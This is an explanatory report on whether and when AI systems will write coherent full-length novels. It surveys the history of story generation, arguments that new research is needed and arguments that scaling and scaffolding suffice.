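# When AI will write full-length novels with coherent plots, and whether that needs research breakthroughs

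## What a machine would have to do to write a novel

Automated story generation is a branch of AI research in which a program writes fiction from a small amount of input. It began in about 1960, and for most of its history the programs wrote stories of a page or so. In the 2020s large language models made much longer texts possible, and forecasters now disagree about when an AI system will write a whole novel with a coherent plot and little or no human help. Some think this needs a new method rather than larger versions of present models, and that nobody can confidently predict when that method will be found. Others think that present methods are enough, or that machines have already written novels in some weaker sense.

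A good part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "write a novel", which covers several events of very different difficulty.

### Five milestones

A full-length novel is a single work of fiction of at least 50,000 words, and more often 80,000 to 120,000. There are five ways a machine could succeed at writing one, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest. What each one means depends on how much a person may help.

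1. *Novel-length text.* The system produces 50,000 words or more, whatever the words are. Human help hardly matters here, since a program that runs in a loop will reach any length.
2. *Consistency.* No fact in one part of the book contradicts a fact in another. A person who reads the draft and corrects the contradictions has done the hard part, so the software has to do its own checking.
3. *A coherent plot.* Events cause one another, set-ups pay off, and the ending follows from what came before. The outline is the thing to watch: someone who hands the system a plan of every chapter has already written the plot.
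4. *A book with readers.* People who could have read something else buy it or finish it. Survey questions about AI-written bestsellers belong here. A person can help by picking the best of a hundred drafts, by editing and by marketing, and only the marketing leaves the machine's authorship untouched.
5. *Prize quality.* Informed judges would put the book among the best novels of its year. It seems fair to allow the light edits that a publisher makes to any novel, but not rewritten chapters.

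One person could expect AI to write a consistent novel in 2027 and a prize-quality one in 2045, so two people who give those different dates may only have different events in mind. Forecasters therefore write a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the event has happened. The date they report is usually a median, meaning the date by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, gives the event a 50% chance.

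Researchers have not settled how much human input a program can receive and still count as the writer of a story. The Gradient's *An Introduction to AI Story Generation* restricts the field to programs that start from "minimal" input, which excludes systems that only turn an existing plot into prose, but it acknowledges that "minimal" is debatable. The word could mean one opening prompt, an opening and a goal, or a handful of plot points for the program to connect, and the books in the training data might count as input too. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 57 research papers, has a separate category for systems in which a person steers the story as it develops. A workable strict standard is that a person supplies a premise of a few sentences and makes no decisions after that. A novel written with more human help can still be an achievement,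 but the person deserves part of the credit.

### How a language model produces a long text

A language model is a program that has learned the statistical relations between small units of text, called tokens, from a very large body of text, and writes by producing one token after another. *Tokens*, a set of teaching notes from GovTech Singapore, divides "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens, including one for the hyphen. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, though the count varies between models. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, and the 50,000-word minimum is about 67,000. The system may generate far more than that because, according to OpenAI, reasoning models also produce internal tokens that never appear in the answer.

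A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. A model with an 8,000-token window has no access to chapter one while writing chapter twenty, unless a person or software adds the relevant passage back into the window. A 200,000-token window holds the whole book, but that doesn't guarantee the model will use a detail from page 12 when it matters on page 300.

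The argument over breakthroughs depends on two more terms. Scale means using more computing power, data and parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) with the same kind of model and training. A fundamental advance, or breakthrough, is a new method or architecture that gives a model an ability that more scale would not have given it.

A lot of engineering falls between scaling up models and making research breakthroughs. A scaffold, for instance, is software that splits the writing into steps, stores notes and calls the model repeatedly. It might request an outline first and then one chapter at a time, while keeping a narrative state, which is a record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads that the software updates as the story grows. None of this alters the model. Whether a novel written this way would show that scale is enough depends on how one classifies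 the scaffold.

Developers can also train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. The score is called the reward signal. Scoring a sum takes almost no effort because the answer is either right or wrong. To score novels, somebody has to decide what makes one draft better than another, and reading both takes days.

### Consistency without a plot

Consistency is easy to mistake for plot coherence, and a story can have the first while it completely lacks the second. Here is an invented one:

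> In March Ines inherits a lighthouse from her aunt and paints the door green. In April a letter comes from her brother in Lisbon, and she puts it in a drawer unread. In May she learns to swim. In July a fishing boat sinks off the point in a storm. In September she sells the lighthouse, green door and all, and moves to the city.

The details here are consistent, since the door stays green and the months run in order. But the letter could be cut, or May and July swapped, without changing anything else. A reader who remembers the letter and expects it to matter will find that nothing comes of it.

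Now suppose the letter warns Ines that the lamp is faulty. She leaves it unread, so the lamp fails in the storm and the boat hits the rocks. She swims out, reaches all but one of the crew, and sells the lighthouse in September because she can't stand the sight of the water. The events are nearly the same, but they now form a plot because each one leads to the next.

The English novelist E. M. Forster made the same distinction in *The Plot* (1927). For him, a king dying and then a queen dying is only a story, and it becomes a plot if the queen dies of grief. A story makes the reader ask what happened next, while a plot makes the reader ask why. Answering the second question takes memory, because a reader who has forgotten the king's death can't work out why the queen died. In return for the reader's remembering, Forster expected the author to leave no loose ends.

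Psychologists have a more exact version. The Gradient summarises work by Tom Trabasso from 1982, in which two events are causally related if one comes before the other and the later one could not have occurred without it. In most such relations, the earlier event makes the later one possible but does not force it. Ines could not have swum out in July without her swimming lessons in May, but the lessons did not make her do it. A writer can test for these relations by deleting an event and seeing what else has to go. In the first version of the lighthouse story almost nothing does, apart from the sale, which needs the inheritance. Later work added that readers also track what the characters want and see many events as steps towards a goal.

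Length makes both properties harder to keep. Five events form 10 pairs that might clash or connect, and 200 events, a modest number for a novel, form 19,900.

Forster didn't think human novelists were good at this. In his view, nearly all novels are feeble at the end, because the author has to wind up the plot and the characters go dead in the process. A machine that wrote disappointing endings would share that weakness with most human novelists. Forster also doubted whether a novel needs a tight plot at all. He thought that Thomas Hardy had emphasized causality more than the form allows, and he gave serious attention to André Gide's *Les Faux-Monnayeurs*, which he read as an assault on plot. So the five milestones need not be reached in order. A book could win a prize with a loose plot, or sell very well with a few contradictions in it. The order reflects what is usually harder, and a forecast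 about one milestone applies only loosely to the next.

### Programs that planned their plots

Long before language models, researchers wrote programs designed to produce causally linked events. Sources differ on which came first. The Gradient mentions a grammar-based generator from 1960 whose details are mostly lost, while *Story Generator Algorithms*, an entry in a Hamburg handbook on narrative theory, starts with Novel Writer, a program from the University of Wisconsin. *Automatic Novel Writing* (Klein, Aeschlimann and colleagues, 1973) reported that the program wrote 2,100-word murder mysteries in under 19 seconds on a Univac mainframe. The user described a weekend party and its guests, including how prone each was to violence or sex. A set of rules then changed the state of this world step by step, while the story followed a fixed sequence of scenes. Despite the program's name, its stories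 were about a twenty-fourth of the minimum length of a novel, and they differed only in who killed whom, how and why, and who found out.

TALE-SPIN, a 1977 program, gave its characters goals. A hungry bear needs honey. To find out where some is, he must ask a friend, and to do that he must walk to the friend's tree. The program breaks each goal into smaller ones until it reaches an action the bear can take immediately, and the story reports his progress. Planning programs from the 1990s onward formalized this idea. For every possible action, the programmer lists the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts it changes (its effects). The planner starts from the ending and searches for an action that would bring it about, then for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and so on back to the opening situation. Every link in this chain is an enabling relation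 in Trabasso's sense, so the plot passes the deletion test almost automatically.

That was not enough. The Gradient points out that if preconditions determine everything that happens, the characters all seem to be working together towards the author's ending. Fabulist, a 2010 planner, therefore also required each character to appear to have its own intentions. A 2014 planner added conflict, which ordinary planning methods avoid because it makes somebody's plan fail.

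None of these programs came near a novel. MINSTREL, which told tales of King Arthur's knights in 1993, managed half a page to a page. BRUTUS wrote impressive stories of betrayal in 1999, but *Story Generator Algorithms* reports that its makers admitted working backwards from a story to a program that could produce it. UNIVERSE was meant to produce longer stories. *Creating Characters in a Story-Telling Universe* (Lebowitz, 1984) presented it as the first phase of a program for continuing serials, modelled on soap operas, which have no ending and so avoid the hardest demand of a plot. Most of these systems were limited by knowledge, because people had to write down by hand what could happen in the story world and what would follow from it, and a novel would need a great deal of this. Language models have roughly the opposite problem. They can produce text about almost any situation, but nothing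 in the way they work guarantees that one event leads to another.

### Fifty thousand words in a month

In 2013 the programmer Darius Kazemi started National Novel Generation Month, a yearly online event in which hobbyists spend November writing a program that generates a novel, then publish the code and at least 50,000 words of output. There are no rules about content, grammar or sense. Whalen's *History and Structure of NaNoGenMo* reports that about 328 people had completed 679 books by 2020. Programs therefore reached novel length years ago, but that is little evidence that they could write a novel. Daly's *Why I love National Novel Generation Month* describes a neural-network project whose 140,000 words of output include the word "sand" 37,000 times because of a prank in the training data.

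In *Narrative Generation in the Wild*, van Stegeren and Theune (2019) reviewed the 61 completed English entries from 2018. They counted 35 that looked like novels, with sentences, paragraphs and chapters, while the others included lists, poems and word art. Only 14 had a narrative structure, though this count is approximate because one of the two researchers made that judgement alone and informally.

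In some entries, a person supplied the plot. *The League of Extraordinarily Dull Gentlemen* has a beginning, an incident, a climax and a resolution because its author specified them in 930 lines of code. The program expanded these into 50,000 words, and in scene after scene each character performs the same action in turn. Other participants wrote only the opening or the ending and let the program fill the middle with near-random text. *The Defeat at Procyon V* consists of 50,000 words of invented technical talk between a fleet commander and an admiral, and it reads as a story because the reader learns from the fixed frame that a battle has taken place.

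A few participants simulated a world and reported what happened in it. In *The Longest Corridor*, one hero after another fights through a passage full of monsters, and later heroes find the remains of those who failed, so earlier chapters affect later ones. *Wheel of Fortune* shows how this approach can fail. Over fifty thousand words, its characters age and die while events drawn from tarot cards happen to them, but no event affects any other, as in the lighthouse story.

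Readers supplied the rest of the coherence. *Doctor, doctor!* pairs random health questions from Yahoo with random answers, and people still make out a hypochondriac and a physician. Van Stegeren and Theune use a borrowed phrase, "charity of interpretation", for readers' tendency to credit a text in a familiar form with more meaning than it has. Because of this tendency, any later claim that a machine's novel "works" should be treated with caution, particularly when the evidence is an excerpt or a quick read.

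Neural networks, the predecessors of today's systems, produced the weakest results. Two entries trained small networks on role-playing biographies and amateur horror stories. The output imitated the style of these texts but was neither coherent nor grammatical.

The 2018 results predate present models and are not evidence about them. Every paper in the survey by Ma and colleagues, which covers January 2021 to April 2025, uses language models of the modern type in some way, and none relies on planning rules alone. Some of the systems still plan, by having the model draft an outline before it writes. The stories had grown to several thousand words, but the survey still listed coherence over long stretches as an unsolved problem. However, the researchers had seldom worked with novel-length stories. Of the two story collections they used most, one contains five-sentence stories and the other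 contains stories that average about 59 sentences.

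## The case that new research is needed

Past failures don't show that a problem needs new research. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, it still made simple grammar mistakes and lost track of whether a character was a man or a woman. Larger and better-trained models have since fixed the grammar, and the same could happen with weak plots. So people who think a coherent novel needs a breakthrough have to name something that a novel requires and explain why a much larger model would still lack it.

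### Six unsolved problems

Proponents of the broadest argument say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think, plan and learn as well as a person, depends on solving six problems in fundamental research. They say that larger models will not solve these problems and that language models have made no progress on any of them. They don't discuss novels, but writing a novel plausibly depends on some of the six much more than on others.

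The clearest case for new research is hierarchical planning, which means carrying out a task made up of smaller tasks, which contain smaller ones still. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Similarly, a novel's plot has turning points, which happen in scenes, which consist of sentences. A sentence in chapter three may be there only because of something that has to happen in chapter thirty. The plan also changes during the writing. A writer who finds that a minor character is more interesting than the hero has to rethink every level of the plan above the current scene. Researchers have proposed systems that learn by trial and error at several levels of task at once, but those who think new research is needed regard hierarchical planning as an open problem.

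Reliability matters too, because a system that is right 90% of the time can be useless for a job that requires 99.999%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, he would guess that unreliability was the reason, though he didn't expect them to disappoint. Errors can accumulate over the length of a novel. Suppose a book has 200 plot events and each one has a 99% chance of fitting with everything before it, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 fit is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per event it rises to 82%, and at 90% it is less than one in a billion.

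But this calculation assumes that nobody checks the draft. Unlike a self-driving car, a program writing a novel can go back and correct its mistakes before anyone sees the book. Readers also forgive a few slips in human novels. Reliability is therefore a serious obstacle for a program that writes straight through, but a smaller one for a program that revises, provided it can spot its own mistakes.

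Generalization and data efficiency probably matter more for an original novel than for a merely coherent one. Generalization is the ability to cope with things that the training data barely covers. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th that it hadn't trained on. A novel that does something new with the form requires much more generalization than a conventional romance, which resembles thousands of books in the training data. Data efficiency is the ability to learn from a few examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 games between humans, about 18 years of continuous play, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Novelists can't practice this way, because a finished draft has no clear result like a win or a loss.

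Continual learning and learning from video look less important. Most models stop learning when their training ends, and continual learning would let them carry on. A novelist learns from her own draft, but a model with the whole book in its context window can consult the draft without learning anything permanently. Video is hard to learn from because a single pixel, unlike a word, means almost nothing. Since a novel consists of words, this difficulty matters only if a model has to learn from video before it can describe physical actions, such as people crossing a room.

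Only one part of this case is an argument against scale. The proponents say that each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes exponentially more training data, and that developers have nearly run out of text. If so, scale will stop helping at some point, although revision offers another way to reduce errors. The rest of the case is that six problems remain unsolved and progress has been slow. The proponents themselves distrust this kind of reasoning. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they say that projecting a trend forward without a theory of its cause amounts to belief in magic, and they accept that this applies to a trend of no progress as well. They have no theory of why larger models would be unable to plan, so they can't rule out that scale will solve the problem.

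They also judge progress by a qualitative reading of the research rather than by benchmarks, so two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether planning has improved. Their argument is also about general intelligence. A system that could do everything a person can do could write a novel, but writing novels may not require all of those abilities. Machine translation became useful without continual learning or learning from video. Anyone applying the six problems to fiction needs a further reason to think that fiction requires solving all of them.

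### Why a library of novels may not be enough

Katherine Elkins, a professor of comparative literature at Kenyon College in Ohio, gives reasons based on fiction itself. Training data normally determines what a model is good at, and developers have trained models on tens of thousands of novels. Meta used one collection of 183,000 books, about a third of them fiction, even though internal documents called the legal risk "medium-high". Yet the models write fiction badly. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) calls this the AI-Fiction Paradox and explains it with three features of fiction that she thinks current models are badly built to handle.

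She calls the first one narrative causation. Events in a good plot have to surprise the reader when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. At the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth finds Darcy arrogant and he finds her merely tolerable. A reader who knows the genre expects them to marry but can't see how they will get there. Darcy's letter then shocks Elizabeth into seeing she has misjudged him, and the reader remembers that Wickham was evasive all along. This requires more than the causal links between events that planning programs could guarantee, since Ines's swimming lessons make the rescue possible but not surprising.

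A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, predicts each token from the ones before it. Elkins argues that this favours likely continuations and gives the model no way to work backwards from an effect, or to keep several plots open until it can choose the best one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more frequent, makes a story more surprising but doesn't make its ending feel inevitable, a quality nobody can judge until the story is complete.

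This argument points to something scaling wouldn't change, since a larger transformer still produces one token after another. But a program needn't make decisions in the order it writes words. A model can outline the book's ending before it writes any of chapter one, and planning programs in the 1990s routinely began from the ending. A scaffold can also have the model generate ten different plots and compare them. Elkins herself suggests that systems that generate several plots and then evaluate them might do better, and reports that the only method her group has found to work is an iterative one with a person involved. So she has identified a limit on writing a story in a single pass. A system that can tell a good plot from a bad one could get around it, but whether models can do that is a separate question.

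The second feature is what Elkins calls informational revaluation, where a late event changes what an early one meant. She starts from Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which less likely words carry more information. A word with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If a model has read "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 1 in 2 and "dragon" a probability of 1 in 1,024, then "mat" carries 1 bit and "dragon" carries 10. In most kinds of writing, the details that matter tend to be those the writer emphasizes or repeats, so statistics are a decent guide to importance.

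Fiction breaks this rule in both directions. Flaubert mentions a barometer, an unusual word that does nothing for the plot. The critic Roland Barthes argued that such details are there to make the fictional world seem real. In a murder mystery, a dull dinner guest can turn out to be the killer, and small talk that looked like background then becomes evidence of motive and opportunity, even though the words on the page haven't changed.

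Elkins thinks that transformers can't make this adjustment because attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts, sets its weights as the model processes the text and can't revise them later. She is only partly right, because a transformer calculates new attention weights for every token it produces. After the murder, it can therefore give the dinner party much more weight than before. But its internal record of the dinner stays fixed, and that record was built before the murder appeared in the text. If the software gives the model the chapter again after the solution, the model can build a new record that reflects the solution.

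The difficulty is also different for a writer. Someone who plans a mystery already knows who the killer is when she writes the dinner party, so she has to make that guest look unimportant rather than discover that he matters. A model that works from an outline is in the same position. Elkins supports her argument with reading tests from 2024. In one, NoCha, models were right 59.8% of the time when a claim about a novel depended on a single sentence and 41.6% when it depended on the whole book. Those models are now old, and a reading test is at best indirect evidence about writing.

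Her third feature is emotional structure. Since 2018 Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun have used software that scores the sentiment of successive passages of a novel and smooths the scores into a curve. They have found clear rises and falls in hundreds of novels, including some with very little plot, such as Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. Elkins argues that a good novelist coordinates feeling across words, sentences, scenes and the whole book. In the lighthouse story, for example, the storm would have more force if the prose about the swimming lessons were already slightly uneasy, months before anything goes wrong. AI fiction tends to lack this coordination. A reviewer of *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novel that Stephen Marche produced largely with AI, complained of an "eerie placidity" even during alarming events.

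Some of Elkins's own evidence favours engineering over new science. She cites a study that found AI stories to be uniformly positive and short of tension. When the researchers added explicit information about story arcs, turning points and emotional intensity during writing, the results improved by more than 40%. A model that improves this much with guidance already has some of the ability.

Architecture is an even weaker explanation for the history she gives, because the older models were in some ways better writers. Elkins and Chun trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on the work of single authors and got distinctive voices, even for writers as unusual as Faulkner and Borges, along with dialogue and characters that stayed convincing for a page or two. Later models became more predictable. A 2025 analysis of 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini found the same plot in country after country, in which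 someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. A comparison of five AI systems in Elkins's laboratory found that they all repeated the same names, places and occupations.

Elkins puts much of this down to what developers do after the initial training. They train models to be safe and agreeable, which probably suppresses the conflict that stories need, and to follow instructions literally, which discourages risks. Researchers also tend to test the models through ordinary chat interfaces with generic prompts. GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors are all transformers, so the architecture can't be the reason the fiction became blander. If developers caused that problem, they can presumably fix it without a breakthrough. But Elkins and Chun never got coherence over a long text from the early models either, so the later training isn't the whole explanation. Elkins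 finds it hard to imagine that the present limits are permanent.

### What the characters know and what the author hides

*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse* adds two abilities to the list, and is unusually explicit about which weaknesses more scale might fix. It is by an undergraduate engineering student in mainland China, who calls it an essay rather than research and disclaims any expertise in literature or AI alignment. The student used AI to help draft, translate and edit the text, and relies mostly on personal reading and a few published findings. The essay's descriptions of AI fiction are therefore one reader's impressions, although several match what Elkins reports.

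The first ability is keeping track of what characters believe about one another. Suppose Ines's brother thinks she read his letter and ignored the warning about the lamp. Ines never opened it and doesn't know he blames her for the sailor's drowning. When he tells her that she always did know best, he means it as an accusation and she takes it as a compliment. The reader knows the letter was never opened and understands both of them. A good novel may depend on dozens of moments like this.

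The number of possible beliefs grows quickly when characters have beliefs about each other's beliefs. With eight characters and one secret, there are eight beliefs about the secret itself, 56 beliefs about what somebody else believes, and 392 at the next level (what Ines thinks her brother thinks the priest knows). An author needs only a few of these but has to choose the right ones and keep them consistent for 400 pages. The student reports that models do well on some tests of this skill and less well on harder ones with more nesting. The student also finds that when a supporting character in long AI fiction returns after a long absence, for example in chapter 47 after appearing in chapter 3, he still fits his description but doesn't seem to have lived through the chapters in between.

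The second ability is authorial intent, by which the student means keeping track of the effect a passage should have on the reader. A writer using an unreliable narrator has to maintain two versions of events, the true one and the narrator's. A mystery writer has to withhold a fact that would make the next paragraph easier to write. The student finds that models often reveal the secret halfway through, and suspects that this is because a coherent next sentence is easier to produce when all the relevant facts are on the page.

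More training data might not help with this, because published novels show the results of an author's decisions but not the reasoning behind them. A model can read that a family quarrel becomes a political one in chapter five, but not why the author put the change there or what she tried first. This argument comes closer than most of the others to showing that scale would fail, but the remedy might only be a different kind of data, such as drafts, outlines and editors' letters. The student also cites an experiment on output length, in which models struggled to write more than about 2,000 words because their fine-tuning contained so few long examples. That shortage is a nuisance for developers, but fixing it doesn't require a new theory.

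The student sorts the weaknesses by what might cure them:

- Scale and more data could partly improve the modelling of a fictional world and the distinctiveness of the prose, though both may hit a ceiling.
- Tracking nested beliefs and holding on to an authorial purpose probably need changes in design.
- Conviction, the sense that a book takes a view of how its characters behave, may need a different training objective, because human raters tend to reward what is broadly acceptable.
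- Nobody has a reliable way to judge whole novels at scale, so developers would struggle to confirm progress on any of the others.

The student sees one cause behind all of these. A novelist selects from her own life, while a model learns from texts in which other people have already made that selection.

The student's idea of a change in design is broader than this report's definition of a breakthrough. It includes external software that stores what each character knows, which is an ordinary scaffold. The student accepts that such software may compensate locally, but doubts that the model could manage without it. That is an interesting question about language models, but a reader who enjoys the finished book has no reason to care whether the characters' secrets were stored in the model or in a separate file. On this point, the essay therefore supports the view that scale alone is insufficient,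 which is weaker than the view that nobody yet knows how to make AI write a coherent novel.

If the claim about lived experience is true, it would be a deeper obstacle. But the student says the best objection is that a rich enough body of text might approximate experience, and asks readers to argue this strongly. The student admits to being furthest from the primary research when discussing conviction, and calls the link between human ratings and bland themes speculative.

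### The claim that no computer ever could

Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, goes much further and argues that computers will never read or write literature. He published what he called a logical proof of this in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021. His popular version in Nautilus, *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, extends the prediction to short stories and even the clumsiest fairy tale.

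Fletcher argues that literature depends on narrative, and narrative on causal reasoning. Neurons pass signals in one direction only, so when neuron A connects to neuron Z, according to Fletcher, the brain is thinking that A causes Z. A computer calculates in its arithmetic logic unit, which can only perform the operations AND, OR and NOT. Fletcher says that these amount to equations, and an equation means the same in either direction. A computer can therefore register that people who buy toothpaste also buy toothbrushes, but it can't grasp that they buy both because they want clean teeth. On this argument, training can't change this, because every program runs on the same kind of logic gate.

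If this argument were sound, neither scaling nor any software breakthrough would enable AI to write coherent novels. The only possibility Fletcher leaves open is some "post-computer" technology that escapes the limits of electronics.

Fletcher's argument from neurons isn't sound. A one-way signal doesn't amount to a thought about causes, because causation requires more than order. Night reliably follows day, for example, but neither causes the other. A brain also doesn't need a matching chain of cells to represent a chain of events. Besides, the circuits in an arithmetic logic unit run one way too, from inputs to output. Fletcher's answer is that a computer's parts operate in time while the logic they carry out is timeless. But the one-way firing of a neuron is also a fact about parts, so by his own distinction it can't show what the brain is thinking.

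He also overlooks software. With different programs, the same logic gates can simulate different causal processes, such as light falling on a surface or a protein folding. The story planners of the last century also ran on ordinary computers, and they stored one-way links from actions to effects, such as from eating honey to the end of the bear's hunger. Fletcher's prediction has failed too. He wrote that the best computers could manage was "word soups" without coherent plots, but the complaint about GPT-4o-mini's 11,800 stories was that nearly all of them had the same plot.

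Chun and Elkins (2022) replied to Fletcher in *Narrative* a year after the proof appeared, drawing on their own experiments with language models. Elkins later wrote that they had argued AI's literary abilities were "not too far off", and she believes events have largely confirmed this. She also wrote the paper on why AI fiction fails. The two positions are compatible because she thinks long fiction is hard for current designs but that this will probably change.

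In *Can computers do narrative?*, Benzon (2022) is impatient with both sides of the debate. In 1976 he and David Hays imagined a program called Prospero that could read a Shakespeare play in some interesting sense, and he privately expected it within about 20 years. By 1996 nothing like it existed, and statistical methods were replacing the symbolic methods on which they had based the idea. Benzon thinks nobody understands narrative well enough, in brains or in computers, to say where the boundary lies between what computers can and can't do. This is a fair objection to any claimed proof that computers can't do narrative, and equally to a confident promise that they will.

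Fletcher still holds his position. Danaylov's *Angus Fletcher* (May 2025) introduces an interview with him about why AI will never replace human "storythinking". But his reasons may have become less specific. In Nautilus he had insisted that the structure of the neuron explained everything, and that emotion and imagination had nothing to do with it. Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Ohio State’s Angus Fletcher* gives the much vaguer explanation that people have the advantage because of emotion, imagination and narrative thinking, though that wording may be an editor's.

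Leslie's essay on the Booker Prize's website, *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, has a similarly absolute title, but in the text he adds a "probably". He wrote it when ChatGPT-4 was the latest version. He imagines a machine winning the prize in 2040, then explains why he thinks this unlikely. His first reason is that language models draw on past writing and produce degraded imitations of it. A model trained on Kazuo Ishiguro would be only "Ishiguro-ish", and later models trained on those imitations would get steadily worse. This effect, known as model collapse, is a good reason to keep human novelists in work, since somebody has to supply fresh text, but it doesn't show that a model trained on human books can't write a good one. Leslie himself gives the best reply to the charge of imitation when he says that what we call originality comes from combining existing stories and styles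 in strange new ways.

His other reason is a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle is solved once we have all the information, while a mystery, such as the nature of love, deepens as we learn more. Leslie thinks that models can solve puzzles but that good novels are mysteries, and that a writer who has walked barefoot on grass can get closer to a mystery than a system that has only words. This may be a reason to doubt that a machine will win the Booker Prize. But Leslie's example of a puzzle is the detective story, so his argument doesn't rule out a machine writing a detective novel with a coherent plot.

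## The case that larger models and better engineering are enough

People who think present methods are enough need only show that the gap between what language models can write now and a good novel is like other gaps that developers have closed by enlarging models, training them on more kinds of task and building better software around them. They have three independent arguments for this.

### From paragraphs to chapters

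The small neural networks that hobbyists entered in National Novel Generation Month in 2018 couldn't produce a grammatical page. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a few months later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls it arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. When Elkins and Chun trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models could keep up an author's voice for a page or two. By 2025 researchers had systems that wrote stories of several thousand words, about the length of a chapter. The basic design, the transformer, stayed the same from GPT-2 onward. A 3,000-word chapter is 30 times as long as a 100-word paragraph, and a 100,000-word novel is about 33 times as long as the chapter, so the step from chapter to novel looks about as large as the step from paragraph to chapter.

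Pachocki thinks log-perplexity tracks most of this progress. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens that actually came next in a text it hadn't seen, so a lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. New abilities came with these modest gains, but it wasn't obvious beforehand which ones would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. They might include writing coherent novels, though nothing in the scores indicates that.

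Better prediction may lead to better plots because predicting a story can require understanding it. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate about scaling between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic (Patel, 2023). The Believer argues that predicting the next passage of a new short story requires understanding its characters' psychology. By the same reasoning, a model that could predict the last chapter of an unfamiliar detective novel would have to work out who did it.

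This trend is weaker evidence about novels than it looks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI calculated the scores on a sample of company code. They therefore don't measure how well the models predict prose. The score also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training done after the prediction stage. Prediction began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The models improved throughout, but for much of that time greater size wasn't the main reason.

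A model can also predict each step well and still have a faulty picture of the whole. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a study of models trained on New York driving directions. They predicted each turn almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. In an earlier experiment, however, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal picture of the board. A model that writes a novel in which every sentence follows smoothly from the last could have either a sound or a faulty picture of the story.

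### Splitting a book into smaller jobs

The decomposition argument is that a scaffold can divide novel writing into a premise, an outline, scenes and a revision, each of which looks small enough for a current model.

Memory used to be the obvious objection. In *AI Novels Are Coming*, Miessler (2025) thought that the technology was almost ready and mainly lacked enough context to hold a long book or series, along with some creativity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now talks about contexts of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is enough for seven 100,000-word novels with space left for notes. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says that the only obstacle to long contexts is the work of running the model, which makes them an engineering problem.

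However, Miessler's imagined author does a lot of the work herself. She writes the outline, then spends hours describing settings and characters to the AI, perhaps in tens of thousands of words. By the strict standard for authorship, the plot is hers, so Miessler is predicting a very good writing tool.

It is also unclear whether a novel can be split into smaller jobs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. If scenes were like that, a novel would be no harder than a scene. But if 30 writers each wrote one chapter from the same outline, the chapters would agree on whatever the outline mentions, while a detail that one writer invented in chapter three couldn't matter in chapter twenty.

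METR's example of a long task that can't be divided is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Revising a novel is similar. If a character now reads her brother's letter in April instead of later, the events that followed from the original scene need new causes. The decomposition argument is therefore stronger for drafting scenes than for outlining and revising, which involve the whole book.

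### Claims that machines couldn't do it

Experts have often said that some ability was beyond neural networks, and then a larger or better-trained one has acquired it. Patel points to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who listed tasks involving the rules of language that such networks could not do. At first glance, GPT-4 seems to do them. Pinker also criticized ChatGPT's lack of common sense, and according to Patel, GPT-4 handled his example correctly within a month.

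The objections Patel gave his Skeptic character in 2023 have also become dated. The Skeptic said that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, and that models were terrible at combining complex information over a long task. He added that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, could give it new abilities. Transformer now credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. Researchers can still argue about whether it creates abilities or brings out hidden ones, but the models can do things they couldn't do before.

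The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen says in his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that he once thought it was magical thinking to expect intelligence from buying more computers, because algorithms seemed to need deep insight. He changed his mind gradually as neural networks grew and became useful for more tasks. He considered GPT-3 the crucial test, because a much larger copy of GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling didn't work.

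Branwen also has a theory of why scale works. He thinks intelligence is an enormous number of small programs for special cases, with no master algorithm, and that a larger model can search for more of these programs. If he is right, models need more of them to plot a novel, rather than a special faculty they now lack. Nobody has established this theory, but Patel's Believer argues that scaling can work before anyone fully understands why, just as people built steam engines a century before they fully understood thermodynamics.

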